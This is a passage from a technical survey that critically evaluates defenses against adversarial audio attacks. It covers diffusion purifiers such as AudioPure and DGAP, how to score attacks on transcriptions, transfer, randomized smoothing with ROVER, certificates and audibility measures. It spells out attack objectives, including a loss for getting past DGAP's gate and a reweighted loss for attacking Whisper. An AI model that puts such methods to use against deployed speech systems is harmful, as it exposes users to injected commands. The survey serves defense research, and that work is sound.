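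A second sign comes from a test that varied both the number of diffusion steps and the perturbation limit. With ten diffusion steps, accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack was 67%, 66% and 68% at limits of 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, so quadrupling the limit did not help the attacker. Much of the lost accuracy may come from the purifier damaging clean speech rather than from the attack. With AudioPure's usual three steps, raising the limit helped the attack more, and accuracy fell from 89% at 0.002 to 53% at 0.016. In a further test with five steps, accuracy reached zero at a limit of 0.05, so the gradient was of some use to the attack.

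### What happened to DiffPure

AudioPure adapts an image defense called DiffPure, which two groups re-evaluated in 2023. Lee and Kim attacked DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the usual limit of 8 brightness levels. DiffPure's accuracy was 81.45% under BPDA and 74.38% under PGD with EOT and adjoint gradients. A diffusion model can remove a given amount of noise in many small steps or a few large ones, so they then replaced the adjoint method with direct backpropagation through a version of the purifier that used fewer steps. When they tested the resulting images on the full purifier, accuracy fell to 46.84%.

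The new attack reversed DiffPure's ranking against adversarially trained classifiers of the same size. Those classifiers kept about 65% accuracy under PGD, while DiffPure scored higher than that under the adjoint attack and far lower under the new one. The effect of individual components was also hard to see under the weaker attack. Another purifier, GDMP, steers the denoising so that the output stays similar to the input. One form of this steering barely changed accuracy under BPDA (74%, compared with 75% without it), but cut it from 38% to 7% under the stronger attack. Lee and Kim recommend backpropagating directly through the whole defense where memory allows, and otherwise using a shortened process, but not the adjoint method.

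*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023) solved the memory problem without shortening the purifier. The attack runs the whole purification once and stores only the signal after each step, which takes little space. It then works backward from the last step, recomputing one step at a time, backpropagating through it and freeing the memory before moving on. Memory use stays almost constant even for 1,000 steps, but the attack has to compute every step twice.

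An accurate gradient can still fade over hundreds of network calls, so Kang and colleagues added a second goal that acts closer to the input:

$$\max_\delta \; L_{\text{class}} + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_t\big[\alpha(t)\, d(x_t, x'_t)\big]$$

Here $x_t$ is the noisy image at step t as noise is added, $x'_t$ is the reconstruction at the same step as noise is removed, d is the distance between them, and α(t) weights the steps. Increasing this distance makes the purifier rebuild the wrong image, and the terms from early in the denoising have a much shorter path back to the input than the classifier's loss does. The attack also continues to modify images that the classifier has already got wrong, because a random defense may produce one wrong answer by chance.

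DiffAttack lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 46.88%, from 70.64% under the adjoint-based attack originally used to test it. That is within a tenth of a point of Lee and Kim's result, which came from a quite different method. The closeness is partly luck, since Lee and Kim's figure varies by more than a point between runs, but the agreement makes it unlikely that either result is a quirk of one attack. Both figures are still upper bounds on DiffPure's accuracy under attack, because a stronger attack could lower it further.

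AudioPure's 84% accuracy under attack was measured with the same kind of gradient that made DiffPure look over 20 points more robust than it was. AudioPure leads adversarial training by 13 points, but the comparison is uneven because attacks on an ordinary classifier can use an exact gradient, while the attack on AudioPure went through a solver. There is good reason to expect a smaller drop for AudioPure than for DiffPure, since it uses three steps instead of a hundred or more, which gives solver errors less chance to build up and the gradient less chance to fade. With only three steps, direct backpropagation should also fit in the memory of an ordinary research GPU, so the size of the drop would be easy to test.

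### A deepfake defense tested with the identity

The gradient problem is more severe for DGAP, a defense that *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* presented in 2026. DGAP protects deepfake detectors against attackers who perturb synthetic speech so that it passes as genuine. Strong purification would also remove the faint artifacts that reveal a fake, so DGAP first purifies a recording lightly and checks how far the detector's score falls. If the drop exceeds a threshold, DGAP purifies the original recording strongly and scores the result. Otherwise, it leaves the recording unchanged.

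The paper reports the equal error rate (EER), which is the error rate at the threshold where the detector accepts fakes and rejects genuine speech at the same rate. Random guessing gives an EER of 50%. Against fixed PGD attacks, DGAP lowered the EER to 4–5% on two detectors, AASIST and RawGAT-ST, and flagged more than 90% of adversarial fakes.

For the adaptive attack, the researchers judged that backpropagating through the purifier would take too much computation. Instead, they ran the real defense on the forward pass, treated it as the identity function on the backward pass, and averaged the gradients over eight random draws. The attack took 20 steps and could change each sample by at most 0.005. They tested it on 120 fake and 120 genuine recordings.

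| Defense | AASIST, clean EER | AASIST, adaptive EER | RawGAT-ST, clean EER | RawGAT-ST, adaptive EER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00% | 64.17% | 0.83% | 23.33% |
| Quantization | 3.33% | 16.67% | 0.83% | 20.00% |
| Band-pass filter | 1.67% | 23.33% | 1.67% | 14.17% |
| DiffPure | 2.50% | 26.67% | 4.17% | 14.17% |
| DGAP | 0.00% | 25.00% | 0.83% | 13.33% |

These results show that an attacker can do much better than the fixed attacks suggested. At this limit, the worst-case EER on the tested recordings is at least 25% for AASIST and 13.33% for RawGAT-ST. The gate flagged only about a third of the adversarial fakes, so most of them did not get the strong purification. The results also show that DGAP barely harms performance on clean speech, which accounts for most of its advantage over DiffPure on RawGAT-ST.

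These results cannot show that DGAP's EER stays this low under a better attack, and there are several reasons to doubt it. On images, DiffPure kept 81% accuracy against BPDA but only 47% against an attack with a better gradient. Twenty steps is also short, since the fixed attack needed 100 steps of PGD to reach a 73% success rate against RawGAT-ST without any defense. In AudioPure's experiments, a purifier that worked on spectrograms, as DGAP's does, kept 84% accuracy after 20 steps but 71% after 100. The paper's abstract says that DGAP "remains effective" under adaptive attack, though the body says that more steps or draws might do more damage.

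The results also don't support a ranking of the defenses. With 120 recordings of each kind, one recording changes a score by 0.83 percentage points. Under attack, DGAP beats DiffPure by one recording on RawGAT-ST and two on AASIST. Quantization scores highest on AASIST, although adaptive attacks had broken it in speech recognition years earlier. Quantization may suit this detector, or it may be poorly tested by a 20-step attack that replaces it with the identity function when computing gradients.

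The attack had another handicap. Because the identity replaces the entire defense on the backward pass, the gradient contains no information about the score drop that triggers the gate. An attacker could aim at the gate directly. With s as the detector's score for "genuine", v as the fake, $\hat v$ as the lightly purified copy of v + δ and η as the gate's threshold, one could minimize

$$-s(v+\delta) + c\,\max\big(0,\; s(v+\delta) - s(\hat v) - \eta\big).$$

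A perturbation passes the gate and fools the detector if it makes the first score high enough and the second term zero. It doesn't have to still work after strong purification. The attacker needs a gradient only through the light purification, and could compute it through a shortened version of the process or step by step, as in DiffAttack.

Computing time limits how thoroughly these defenses can be tested. On AASIST, the light pass takes about 6 seconds per recording and the strong pass another 42. The adaptive attack runs the defense 160 times, which takes between 16 minutes and two hours per recording on one GPU if the runs are sequential. Computing a gradient through the purifier would take several times longer. An evaluator with a fixed compute budget could instead attack 20 recordings with better gradients and more steps. That would give a less precise average, but a much better idea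 of whether the defense can be broken.

Three years before DGAP appeared, image researchers had documented that such stand-in gradients are weak against diffusion purifiers. Audio researchers are now using the same evaluation method, but these experiments can't show whether audio defenses will lose as much robustness under stronger attacks as image defenses did.

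## What it means to defend a whole transcription

A spoken-digit classifier or a deepfake detector gives one answer per recording, so an attack either changes the answer or doesn't. But a transcription can be wrong in one word or in all of them, and an attacker may want a particular sentence, a particular mistake or just garbled text. Evaluators therefore have to choose what counts as a failure, and that choice can determine whether a defense looks good.

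### One sentence, four criteria

Suppose someone says "please do not unlock the front door", and an attacker wants the recognizer to output "unlock the front door". The table scores five possible outputs of a defended recognizer.

| Output | Exact match to the target | WER to the target | WER to the truth | "Not" lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlock the front door | yes | 0% | 43% | yes |
| unlock the front doors | no | 25% | 57% | yes |
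| please do unlock the front door | no | 50% | 14% | yes |
| peas to knot a lock of fun tour | no | 200% | 114% | yes |
| please do not unlock the front door | no | 75% | 0% | no |

Under exact match, only the first output counts as a failure of the defense, although a voice assistant would probably obey the second one too. WER to the target reflects an attacker's partial success, but it ranks the garbled output as a better defense than the correct transcription. WER to the truth ranks those two correctly, but it scores the third output as nearly perfect, even though that output reverses the speaker's meaning. If the defense's claim is that WER to the truth stays below 50%, even the first output, which is the attacker's own sentence, counts as a success. Checking for a critical word catches all four bad outputs, but someone has to decide in advance which word matters.

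The right criterion depends on how the transcription is used. Olivier and Raj (2022), in *There is more than one kind of robustness*, give the example of a platform that transcribes uploads to filter out hateful speech. An attacker who wants to get hateful speech past the filter only needs the recognizer to miss the hateful words, while one who wants an innocent recording blocked has to make the recognizer output hateful words that nobody spoke.

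The criterion can also change the result of a comparison. Their study attacked Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognizer, which had learned from a very large and varied set of recordings, and compared it with a transformer trained only on audiobooks. The targeted attack produced its exact sentence on 53% of recordings with the small multilingual Whisper, and on 100% with the audiobook model. Under an untargeted attack at an SNR of 35 dB, the two had almost the same WER, 75% and 76%. Whisper's training therefore appears to help by one criterion and not by the other. (The targeted test used only 17 recordings. The stated rule was also that a success needs an SNR above 30 dB, but the successes on the largest model average 26.6 dB, so the rule can't have applied to all of them.)

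Real outputs can be as ambiguous as the invented ones. Hussain and colleagues published sample transcripts from WaveGuard, their detector that compares transcripts before and after a transform. One attack, which Qin and colleagues designed to survive room acoustics, had the target transcript "hey google cancel my medical appointment". After quantization, the recognizer output "hey de laggle cancel my medical appointment". By exact match, quantization blocked the attack, but the harmful part of the command is intact. The WER is 33% to the target and 100% to the original speech.

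### Blocking the command without recovering the speech

A defense may block the attacker's sentence without recovering what the speaker said. In the same set of samples, four of the five transforms recovered most of the original sentence after an ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack, and quantization got all but one of its nine words right. The fifth, filtering, produced "srown to withe cot gom", which is closer to the attacker's "browse to evil dot com". None of the five recovered the sentence after the attack designed for room acoustics. Hussain and colleagues found that recovery worked best against the psychoacoustic attack, whose perturbations were the most fragile.

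The gap between blocking and recovering is clearest in an experiment where the attacker is protecting privacy. *IO-RAE* (Zhu, Du and colleagues, 2026) alters recordings so that eavesdroppers and their speech recognizers get the sensitive words wrong. It picks out the keywords, uses a language model to generate plausible replacements, and finds when each keyword occurs. It then lowers the volume of the original word and adds noise at that point to push the recognizer towards the replacement. The recording also carries hidden data that lets an authorized listener remove the changes.

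Zhu and colleagues then ran their altered recordings through seven transforms. The table shows results for four of them on 200 Common Voice recordings. Targeted success means the recognizer produced the intended replacements, and untargeted success means it got the keywords wrong in any way.

| Transform | Targeted success | WER to the target | Untargeted success | WER to the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
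| None | 96.5% | 0.6% | 100% | 16.2% |
| Quantization | 59% | 6.9% | 98.5% | 17.1% |
| MP3 | 25% | 13.4% | 100% | 18.3% |
| Median smoothing | 13.5% | 24.2% | 100% | 29.2% |
| Average smoothing | 8% | 22.7% | 100% | 24.1% |

With average smoothing, the keywords stayed hidden in every recording, even though more than nine in ten targeted attacks failed. An evaluator who looked only at targeted success would therefore overrate the defense. Across all seven transforms, targeted success on Common Voice fell to between 8% and 59%, but untargeted success never dropped below 98.5%. On the two other collections of recordings, targeted success was 4.5% to 68.5%, and untargeted success was again at least 98.5%.

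The transforms that blocked the most targets also left transcripts further from the truth than using no transform. Median smoothing raised the WER to the truth from 16% to 29%, perhaps because it damaged words that the attack had not changed. Both WER columns are hard to interpret because the attack changes only a few words per sentence. The original transcript has a WER of only about 16% to the target, and the output after either kind of smoothing was further from the target than that. A WER of 16% to the truth also looks mild, even though the missing words are the ones that matter.

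The altered recordings in this experiment had average SNRs between about −12 and 3 dB, and the attack had made the keywords themselves quieter, so some of the information was lost. The experiment therefore doesn't show that transforms fail to recover speech from quiet perturbations.

Detectors reject a recording instead of trying to recover its correct transcript. This works well against an attacker who wants to unlock a door, but poorly against one who wants to prevent transcription, because a rejected recording has no transcript either.

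### Does a longer output make attacks harder?

Hussain and colleagues argue that lessons from broken image defenses don't all carry over to speech, because a speech recognizer outputs a sequence. To get past a transform g, an attacker on an image classifier needs the input x and its transformed version g(x) to receive the same wrong label. An attacker on a speech recognizer needs both versions to produce the symbol the attacker wants in every frame, and each frame's output also depends on other frames. Abdullah and colleagues similarly argue that recurrent networks complicate the attacker's optimization because the attacker has to consider all time steps at once.

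By this argument, a five-second clip at 50 frames per second gives 500 conditions for the speech attack and two for the image attack. Counting conditions exaggerates the difficulty, though. CTC accepts any alignment that reduces to the target text, so no particular frame has to hold a particular letter. Attacks on undefended recognizers already have to get the whole sequence right, and they routinely succeed. The defense adds a second version of the audio, and the extra difficulty depends on how much the two versions conflict. Filtering barely raised the noise that the attack on WaveGuard needed. The attack by Tramèr and colleagues on temporal dependency had to make the transcriptions of several cuts of a clip agree, which raised the noise by about 1 dB.

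Sequences can still cause real trouble for an attacker. When Olivier and Raj ran the usual Carlini–Wagner attack on Whisper, it often failed, and they found that the first word fragment of the output was especially hard to change. Whisper predicts each fragment from the ones before it, so a wrong start can spoil the rest. They gave the first fragment twice the weight of the others in the loss:

$$L = \frac{1}{N+1}\Big[2\,L_1 + \sum_{i=2}^{N} L_i\Big]$$

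where $L_i$ is the loss on fragment i of a target with N fragments. For ten fragments, this raises the first one's share of the loss from 10% to 18%. With this change the attack produced the exact target on 53% to 100% of recordings, depending on the model. An evaluator who had stopped at the standard attack might have credited the difficulty to Whisper's robustness.

The argument also applies only to targeted attacks. An untargeted attacker doesn't have to control every frame, only cause a few errors, so longer speech is harder to defend. If a perturbation has a 5% chance of corrupting each word independently, a one-word command is transcribed correctly 95% of the time, but a 20-word sentence only 36% of the time. Hussain and colleagues tested their adaptive attack only with full target phrases, which they considered the more serious threat. The untargeted attack in their study was the hardest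 to detect, even though it wasn't adapted to the detector.

An attack that changes the meaning with a small change in wording could be even harder for such a detector to catch. If the recognizer outputs "please do now unlock the front door" and the transform restores "not", the two transcripts differ by one letter in 35, a CER of 3%. A detector that flagged such a small difference would probably also reject a lot of ordinary speech, so the attacker can succeed even when the transform removes the perturbation.

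Some attackers don't have to target the word sequence. Multilingual versions of Whisper first predict the language of a recording, which is a classification problem with one answer. Olivier and Raj attacked only that prediction, using 30 steps of PGD and perturbations at 45 dB. WER rose above 100% for Armenian and Lithuanian, for which Whisper had little training data, and to 75% or more in some cases for Czech, Danish and Indonesian. The output was mostly a nonsensical mixture of two languages. A single perturbation at about 40 dB, computed once and added to every recording, raised WER by 20 to 40 points.

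### Attacks that carry over to other models

An adversarial example transfers if it was built for one model and also works on another. Transfer matters to an attacker who can't see the target system's weights, and to a defender who wants to run two recognizers and distrust any recording on which they disagree.

Attacks on images often transfer between models, but in tests by Abdullah and colleagues, targeted attacks built with gradients almost never transferred between speech recognizers. *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2021) offers a different explanation, suggesting that the perturbations were fitted too closely to one model and that a perturbation's robustness may matter more than the models' similarity. Its example is CommanderSong, whose developers added random noise during the search and obtained commands that transferred from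 an open-source recognizer to a commercial one. This explanation fits the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for the quietest perturbation that works on one model and so leaves little margin for differences in another.

Olivier and Raj tested transfer in their 2022 comparison of seven recognizers. The table shows some of their results. A high WER to the truth means that the untargeted attack transferred, and a low WER to the target means that the targeted attack did.

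| Built on | Tested on | Untargeted attack at 25 dB: WER to the truth | Targeted attack: WER to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer with CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder | 14% | 96% |
| Recurrent with CTC | Recurrent encoder-decoder, same encoder | 121% | 86% |
| Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 base, 100 hours | 80% | 48% |
| Wav2Vec2 base, 100 hours | Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | 84% | 61% |
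| Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | Wav2Vec2 large | 46% | 91% |
| Wav2Vec2 large | Wav2Vec2 base, 960 hours | 37% | 63% |

Targeted attacks still failed to transfer between the older recognizers, even when the two shared an encoder, but they partly transferred between Wav2Vec2 models. These models first learn from unlabeled speech and then get a smaller amount of training on transcripts (fine-tuning). The two base models started from the same pretrained network, but the large one did not, so shared weights can't explain all of the transfer. Attacks transferred much better from the large model to the base models than in the other direction.

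A WER of 48% to the target means roughly half of the attacker's words appeared correctly in the transcript. Exact match would probably count nearly all of these attempts as failures, and could hide the difference between the Wav2Vec2 models and the others. Untargeted attacks transferred much more strongly, which a study of only targeted attacks would have missed.

Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, found that companies that fine-tune a public model get almost no protection from keeping the resulting weights private. They built untargeted perturbations on the public models, at an SNR of at least 27 dB, and tested them on the fine-tuned versions without querying those versions first. Across four recognizers and three languages, average WER rose from 16.4% to 92.6%.

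Their defense trains the private model on perturbations built for the public one, among other measures, and reduces average WER under attack to 27.8%. That attack is not adapted to the defense, so they also tested an attacker who knows the training method, applies it to the public model with different data, and attacks the resulting copy. Across six combinations of recognizer and language, WER averaged about 24% under the original attack and 43% under the new one, compared with 16% on clean speech. The defense still helps a lot, but the 27.8% in the abstract was measured against the weaker attack. An attacker with the defended model's actual weights might raise WER further.

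These results weaken the case for defenses that reject a recording when two recognizers transcribe it differently. Such a defense can catch a targeted attack that works on only one of the recognizers, which made it reasonable when attacks almost never transferred. It is riskier if both recognizers come from the same public model, since both may then output parts of the attacker's sentence. Even with unrelated recognizers, failure to transfer shows only that the second recognizer isn't fooled by an attack that ignored it. An attacker who knows both can target them together by adding their losses, as Pizarro and colleagues did with number formats.

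A disagreement detector can still raise an alarm when an untargeted attack transfers to the second recognizer, because the two recognizers may make different errors. Given "open the door", one may output "hope on the floor" and the other "oven a tour". But a defender who planned to replace the first recognizer's text with the second's gets nothing useful. WER against the correct transcript doesn't show how often the two outputs differ, because two transcripts that each have a WER of 90% may be identical or have no words in common. An evaluation of a disagreement detector would have to measure the distance between the two outputs directly, under an attack designed to keep that distance small.

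### Voting word by word

Randomized smoothing has to combine the outputs of its noisy runs. With a classifier, it can pick the most common label, but when the outputs are sentences, they may all differ. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* reports that 100 noisy copies of a recording typically gave 100 different transcripts, even with the most stable models and fairly mild noise.

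Voting on each word works much better than voting on whole sentences. If a recognizer gets each word of a 20-word sentence right 80% of the time, it gets the whole sentence right about 1% of the time. In 100 attempts, the correct sentence appears about once, as does each wrong one, so a vote on whole sentences can't reliably identify it. With a vote on each word across 16 attempts, the correct word wins an outright majority 99.3% of the time, so all 20 words are right in about 87% of cases. These figures assume that errors are independent, which is generous because a mumbled word is difficult on every attempt.

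Olivier and Raj therefore used Recognizer Output Voting Error Reduction (ROVER), which the US standards institute NIST introduced in 1997 to combine different recognizers. It works in two steps:

1. Take the first transcript as a base and align each of the others to it, using edit distance and the time at which each word occurs. This gives a row of slots, each with several candidate words or a silence.
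2. In each slot, pick the most frequent candidate.

ROVER combines the transcriptions "open the door no", "open a door now" and "oven the door now" into the correct sentence, "open the door now", which none of the three had. A vote on whole sentences would be a three-way tie. On clean recordings with added noise of standard deviation 0.02, DeepSpeech2 had a WER of 63% with a single transcription, 69% with a majority vote over 100 transcriptions, and 50% with ROVER over 16. Fine-tuning on noisy speech and then applying ROVER lowered the WER to 12%.

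The full defense also forced the targeted Carlini–Wagner attack to use much larger perturbations. The attack needed an SNR of 27 dB against the undefended recognizer and 16 dB against MP3 compression. When the defense added noise of 0.01, the attack needed 14 dB against the fine-tuned version and 10 dB against the version with a noise-reduction filter. With noise of 0.02, it needed 8 and 5 dB, respectively. The perturbation at 5 dB is more than 12 times as large as the one at 27 dB.

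Voting contributed nothing to that increase. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* lists six configurations both with and without ROVER, and in each one the SNR under attack was the same either way. The attacker's sentence came out more accurately with voting, and in one case its WER fell from 13% to 6%. This makes sense, because ROVER recovers whatever sentence lies behind the noisy transcriptions, and once an attack has succeeded, that is the attacker's sentence. Fine-tuning on noisy speech provides much of the robustness by itself. It lowered the attack's SNR from 27 to 15 dB with no noise added at test time, and adding the noise lowered it further to 8 dB.

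### A certificate for the word error rate

All of these results depend on particular attacks. Randomized smoothing can also support a proof that covers every perturbation up to a certain size, and Olivier and Raj extended the proof from labels to transcripts. They turn the transcript into a yes-or-no question: is its WER to some fixed sentence s below a threshold k? Let f be the recognizer with one fresh draw of Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ. If

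$$\Pr[\text{WER}(f(x), s) < k] \ge p > 0.5,$$

then

$$\Pr[\text{WER}(f(x+\delta), s) < k] > 0.5 \quad \text{for every } \|\delta\|_2 < R, \qquad R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. In the worst case, all the noise draws that give a good transcript lie on one side of a plane, and the attacker pushes the whole cloud of draws straight across it. The probability of a good transcript then falls from p to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \|\delta\|_2/\sigma)$. With σ = 0.02 and p = 0.9, a perturbation of norm 0.01 can reduce it to 78% at most, and one of norm 0.026 can reduce it to 50%.

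That radius is tiny for audio. Ten seconds at 16,000 samples per second is 160,000 samples. If the speech has a root-mean-square level of 0.04, its norm is 0.04 × √160,000 = 16, and the certified SNR is

$$20\log_{10}\frac{16}{0.0256} \approx 56 \text{ dB}.$$

The perturbation would change a typical sample by about two units on the 16-bit scale. The attacks on Whisper described above used perturbations at 45 dB or louder, so the certificate covers none of them. (One passage of the paper gives the noise levels as 0.1 and 0.2 instead of 0.01 and 0.02. Using 0.2 by mistake would make the certificate look 20 dB stronger.)

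Olivier and Raj never computed the certificate for a recording, because estimating p with useful confidence can take tens of thousands of runs of the recognizer. More computation would help less than one might expect. The table shows roughly how many runs an evaluator needs to establish each value of p with 99.9% confidence if every run passes, and what that p certifies for the same ten-second recording.

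| p | Runs needed, all passing | Radius R | Certified SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 16 | 0.008 | 66 dB |
| 0.9 | 66 | 0.026 | 56 dB |
| 0.99 | 690 | 0.047 | 51 dB |
| 0.999 | 6,900 | 0.062 | 48 dB |

Using a hundred times as many runs gains about 8 dB over the second row. Adding more noise would also enlarge the radius, but certifying an SNR of 30 dB at p = 0.9 would require noise with a standard deviation of about 0.4, ten times the level of the speech. Longer recordings are harder to certify at a given SNR because the norm of the speech grows with its length while the radius stays the same.

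The certificate also guarantees only stability, not correctness, because the sentence s is the system's own prediction. A threshold of 20% on a ten-word sentence still allows one wrong word, which could reverse the meaning if that word is "not". ROVER chooses s by voting across noisy runs, but the proof guarantees only that more than half of the individual runs stay close to s, not that the vote does.

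A vote can fail even when most runs are good. Suppose the speaker says "call my wife this evening", the attacker wants "send her money right now", and k is 50%.

| Run | Output | WER to the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | send her wife this evening | 40% |
| 2 | call my money right evening | 40% |
| 3 | call my wife this now | 20% |
| 4 | send her money right now | 100% |
| 5 | send her money right now | 100% |
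| Vote | send her money right now | 100% |

Three of the five runs meet the threshold, but each of the attacker's words still wins its position by three votes to two. Real errors would rarely fall in this pattern, but a proof has to cover the worst case.

The same reasoning can cover the vote, but with a smaller certified radius. One can treat 16 noisy copies of the recording as a single long input and the vote as part of the model. The attacker's perturbation then appears 16 times, which multiplies its norm by four and divides the certified radius by four, a reduction of 12 dB. To match the radius of a single run at p = 0.9, the voted transcript could miss the threshold only about once in seven million attempts.

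## Measuring whether a perturbation can be heard

Researchers who find a way past their own defense often add that the successful attack is loud enough for people to hear. Hussain and colleagues argue this for WaveGuard's two strongest transforms, and Pizarro and colleagues for their hybrid detectors. If they are right, the defense at least makes the attack easier to notice when someone is listening. But a decibel figure is only one measure of a perturbation's size. It doesn't show what a listener would hear, or whether a better attack could have been quieter.

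### One perturbation on several scales

The simplest measure is the largest change to any sample. Some papers give it on the 16-bit scale, which runs from −32,768 to 32,767, and others on a scale from −1 to 1, where a change of 500 becomes 0.015. Peak-relative decibels compare this change with the largest sample of the speech:

$$\text{dB}_x(\delta) = 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_n|\delta_n|}{\max_n|x_n|}$$

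The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the norms of the speech and the perturbation, so it depends on every sample rather than only the peaks. Hussain and colleagues report that a change of 500 was −29.4 dB relative to the peak of their recordings, which implies that the speech peaked at about 14,800. The table shows three perturbations with a peak of 500, each added to one second of speech with a root-mean-square (RMS) level of 0.04.

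| Perturbation | Largest change | Peak-relative level | SNR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every sample changed by 500 | 0.015 | −29.4 dB | 8 dB |
| Changes spread evenly between −500 and 500 | 0.015 | −29.4 dB | 13 dB |
| One sample changed by 500, the rest left alone | 0.015 | −29.4 dB | 50 dB |

Anyone who mistook −29 dB by peak for an SNR of 29 dB would think the noise almost imperceptible by the rule of thumb that Olivier and Raj use. Attacks that step by the sign of the gradient tend to push many samples close to the limit, so 8 to 13 dB is more realistic. That is well short of the 20 dB at which Olivier and Raj consider noise acceptable. (Speech twice as loud would raise each SNR by 6 dB.)

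Hussain and colleagues support their claim of audibility with a different comparison. They note that −31 dB is roughly the difference between the background noise in a quiet room and a person talking, a figure they take from Carlini and Wagner. But people usually measure room noise by its average level, not its peak, and they routinely ignore the noise of a quiet room. A perturbation of 500 is probably audible, but the SNR is better evidence for that than this comparison.

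The formulas are sometimes wrong. Olivier and Raj print the SNR as log₁₀(20‖x‖/‖δ‖), with the 20 inside the logarithm instead of in front of it. If the speech has ten times the norm of the perturbation, the correct SNR is 20 dB, but the printed formula gives 2.3. The perturbation limit they derive from the SNR is correct, so the error probably did not affect their experiments. *Audio Adversarial Examples: Attacks Using Vocal Masks* (2021) defines distortion as the intensity of the whole adversarial recording, not just the perturbation, relative to the original. If the perturbation is unrelated to the speech and the SNR is 13 dB, this formula gives +0.2 dB.

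Segmental SNR averages the decibel values of short frames, so a pause can count as much as speech. Suppose half of a clip is speech with an RMS level of 0.0565 and the other half is a pause with a level of 0.001. The overall level is still 0.04, so the evenly spread perturbation from the table has the same SNR of 13 dB. Its segmental SNR is 16 dB during the speech and −19 dB during the pause, for an average of about −1 dB. The lower average reflects the fact that noise is easier to hear in a pause. But if the pause had a level of 0.0001, the average would fall to −11 dB even though the noise would be the same.

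None of these numbers depends on pitch. Perceptual Evaluation of Speech Quality (PESQ) does take hearing into account. It compares an altered recording with the original to predict how listeners would rate its quality. Engineers developed PESQ for telephone networks, and Abdullah and colleagues object that such measures mainly capture jitter, lost packets and white noise, which attacks don't produce. They also reject the plain norm, because audio can sound jarring even when its norm is small.

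### Masking

A loud sound makes quieter sounds at nearby frequencies harder to hear. Suppose a 1,000 Hz tone plays at 70 dB and raises the threshold of hearing at 1,100 Hz from 5 to 50 dB. A second tone at 1,100 Hz and 40 dB would be easy to hear by itself, but the first tone hides it. At 4,000 Hz, where the threshold is still about 5 dB, the second tone would be audible. The first tone is 30 dB louder than the second in both cases, so the SNR is the same.

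Masking also continues after a loud sound ends. The ear needs up to a few hundred milliseconds to recover, and may miss a quieter sound at the same frequency in the meantime.

A psychoacoustic attack uses a model of these effects to calculate the masking threshold H for each short frame n and frequency k of the original recording. It then keeps the perturbation's level P below the threshold as far as it can, for instance by penalizing the total excess:

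$$E(\delta) = \sum_{n,k} \max\big(0,\; P_\delta(n,k) - H_x(n,k)\big)$$

The quieter tone in the example has an excess of zero at 1,100 Hz and 35 dB at 4,000 Hz. Schönherr and colleagues used this principle in an attack on Kaldi, a widely used speech recognition toolkit, and Qin and colleagues used it in another attack. When Olivier and Raj ran the second attack, its SNR was within 3 dB of the ordinary Carlini–Wagner attack's. A table of SNRs would therefore not show most of the benefit masking is meant to provide.

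Masking excess can misjudge what a listener will hear, because the threshold describes average hearing and depends on an assumed playback volume. A listener who turns up the volume may hear noise that is below the threshold. An attack may also be unable to keep all of its noise below the threshold. Qin and colleagues made versions of their attack that survive simulated room acoustics and asked people whether they heard any noise. Listeners heard noise in 6% of clean recordings, 83% of the adversarial recordings that used masking and 100% of those that didn't. In a direct comparison, they judged the masked version less distorted 91% of the time.

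### Dompteur

Eisenhofer, Schönherr and colleagues (2021), in *Dompteur*, accept that adversarial examples will always exist and try to make them audible. Ordinary recognizers respond to sounds that people cannot hear, which gives an attacker somewhere to hide. Dompteur removes those sounds and retrains Kaldi on what is left. It calculates the masking threshold H for the incoming audio and deletes every component S that does not rise far enough above it:

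$$M(n,k) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } S(n,k) \le H(n,k) + \Phi \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

With Φ = 0, the filter removes sound that people cannot hear, according to the model. With a higher Φ, it also removes some sound they can hear. A second filter removes everything outside 200 to 7,000 Hz.

Ordinary Kaldi uses parts of speech that people cannot hear. When Eisenhofer and colleagues filtered these parts out of clean speech, its word error rate (WER) rose from 5.90% to 8.74%. Dompteur with Φ = 0 had a WER of 6.10% on the filtered speech and 6.33% on unfiltered speech.

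They then attacked Dompteur with full knowledge of it and no limit on the perturbation. They tried to make it transcribe 50 recordings, each about five seconds long, as "send secret financial report". They ran the attack with four step sizes and kept the quietest successful perturbation for each recording. The table shows the main results.

| System | Successful attacks | Mean segmental SNR of the successes |
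|---|---|---|
| Kaldi, attack without masking | 50 of 50 | 5.8 dB |
| Kaldi, attack with masking | 37 of 50 | 8.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 0 | 50 of 50 | 3.4 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 6 | 46 of 50 | −4.7 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 9 | 27 of 50 | −7.1 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 12 | 2 of 50 | −15.6 dB |
| Dompteur, Φ = 14 | 0 of 50 | – |

Eisenhofer and colleagues state in their introduction that Dompteur forces the attacker to add 24.33 dB of noise on average. That figure is the difference between 8.7 dB, from 37 successful attacks on Kaldi, and −15.6 dB, from only two on Dompteur. The increase was about 13 dB at Φ = 6, where the attack nearly always worked, and about 5 dB at Φ = 0.

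Much of the 24.33 dB may also come from the attack's step size. The two successes at Φ = 12 came at the two largest step sizes, one at each, and large steps produce loud noise even when there is no defense. Without masking, the attack on ordinary Kaldi succeeded on all 50 recordings at both the smallest and the largest step size, but the mean segmental SNR fell from 5.8 dB at the smallest to −13.7 dB at the largest. At equal step sizes, the two perturbations against Dompteur were only 4 to 5 dB noisier than the average one against Kaldi. Two examples are too few to tell how much of the noise the defense caused. An attacker could also find a solution with large steps and then reduce the noise with small ones, much as the Carlini–Wagner attack lowers its limit on loudness after each success. This attack did not do so effectively, since its mean SNR was −13.7 dB at the largest step size even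 against an undefended recognizer.

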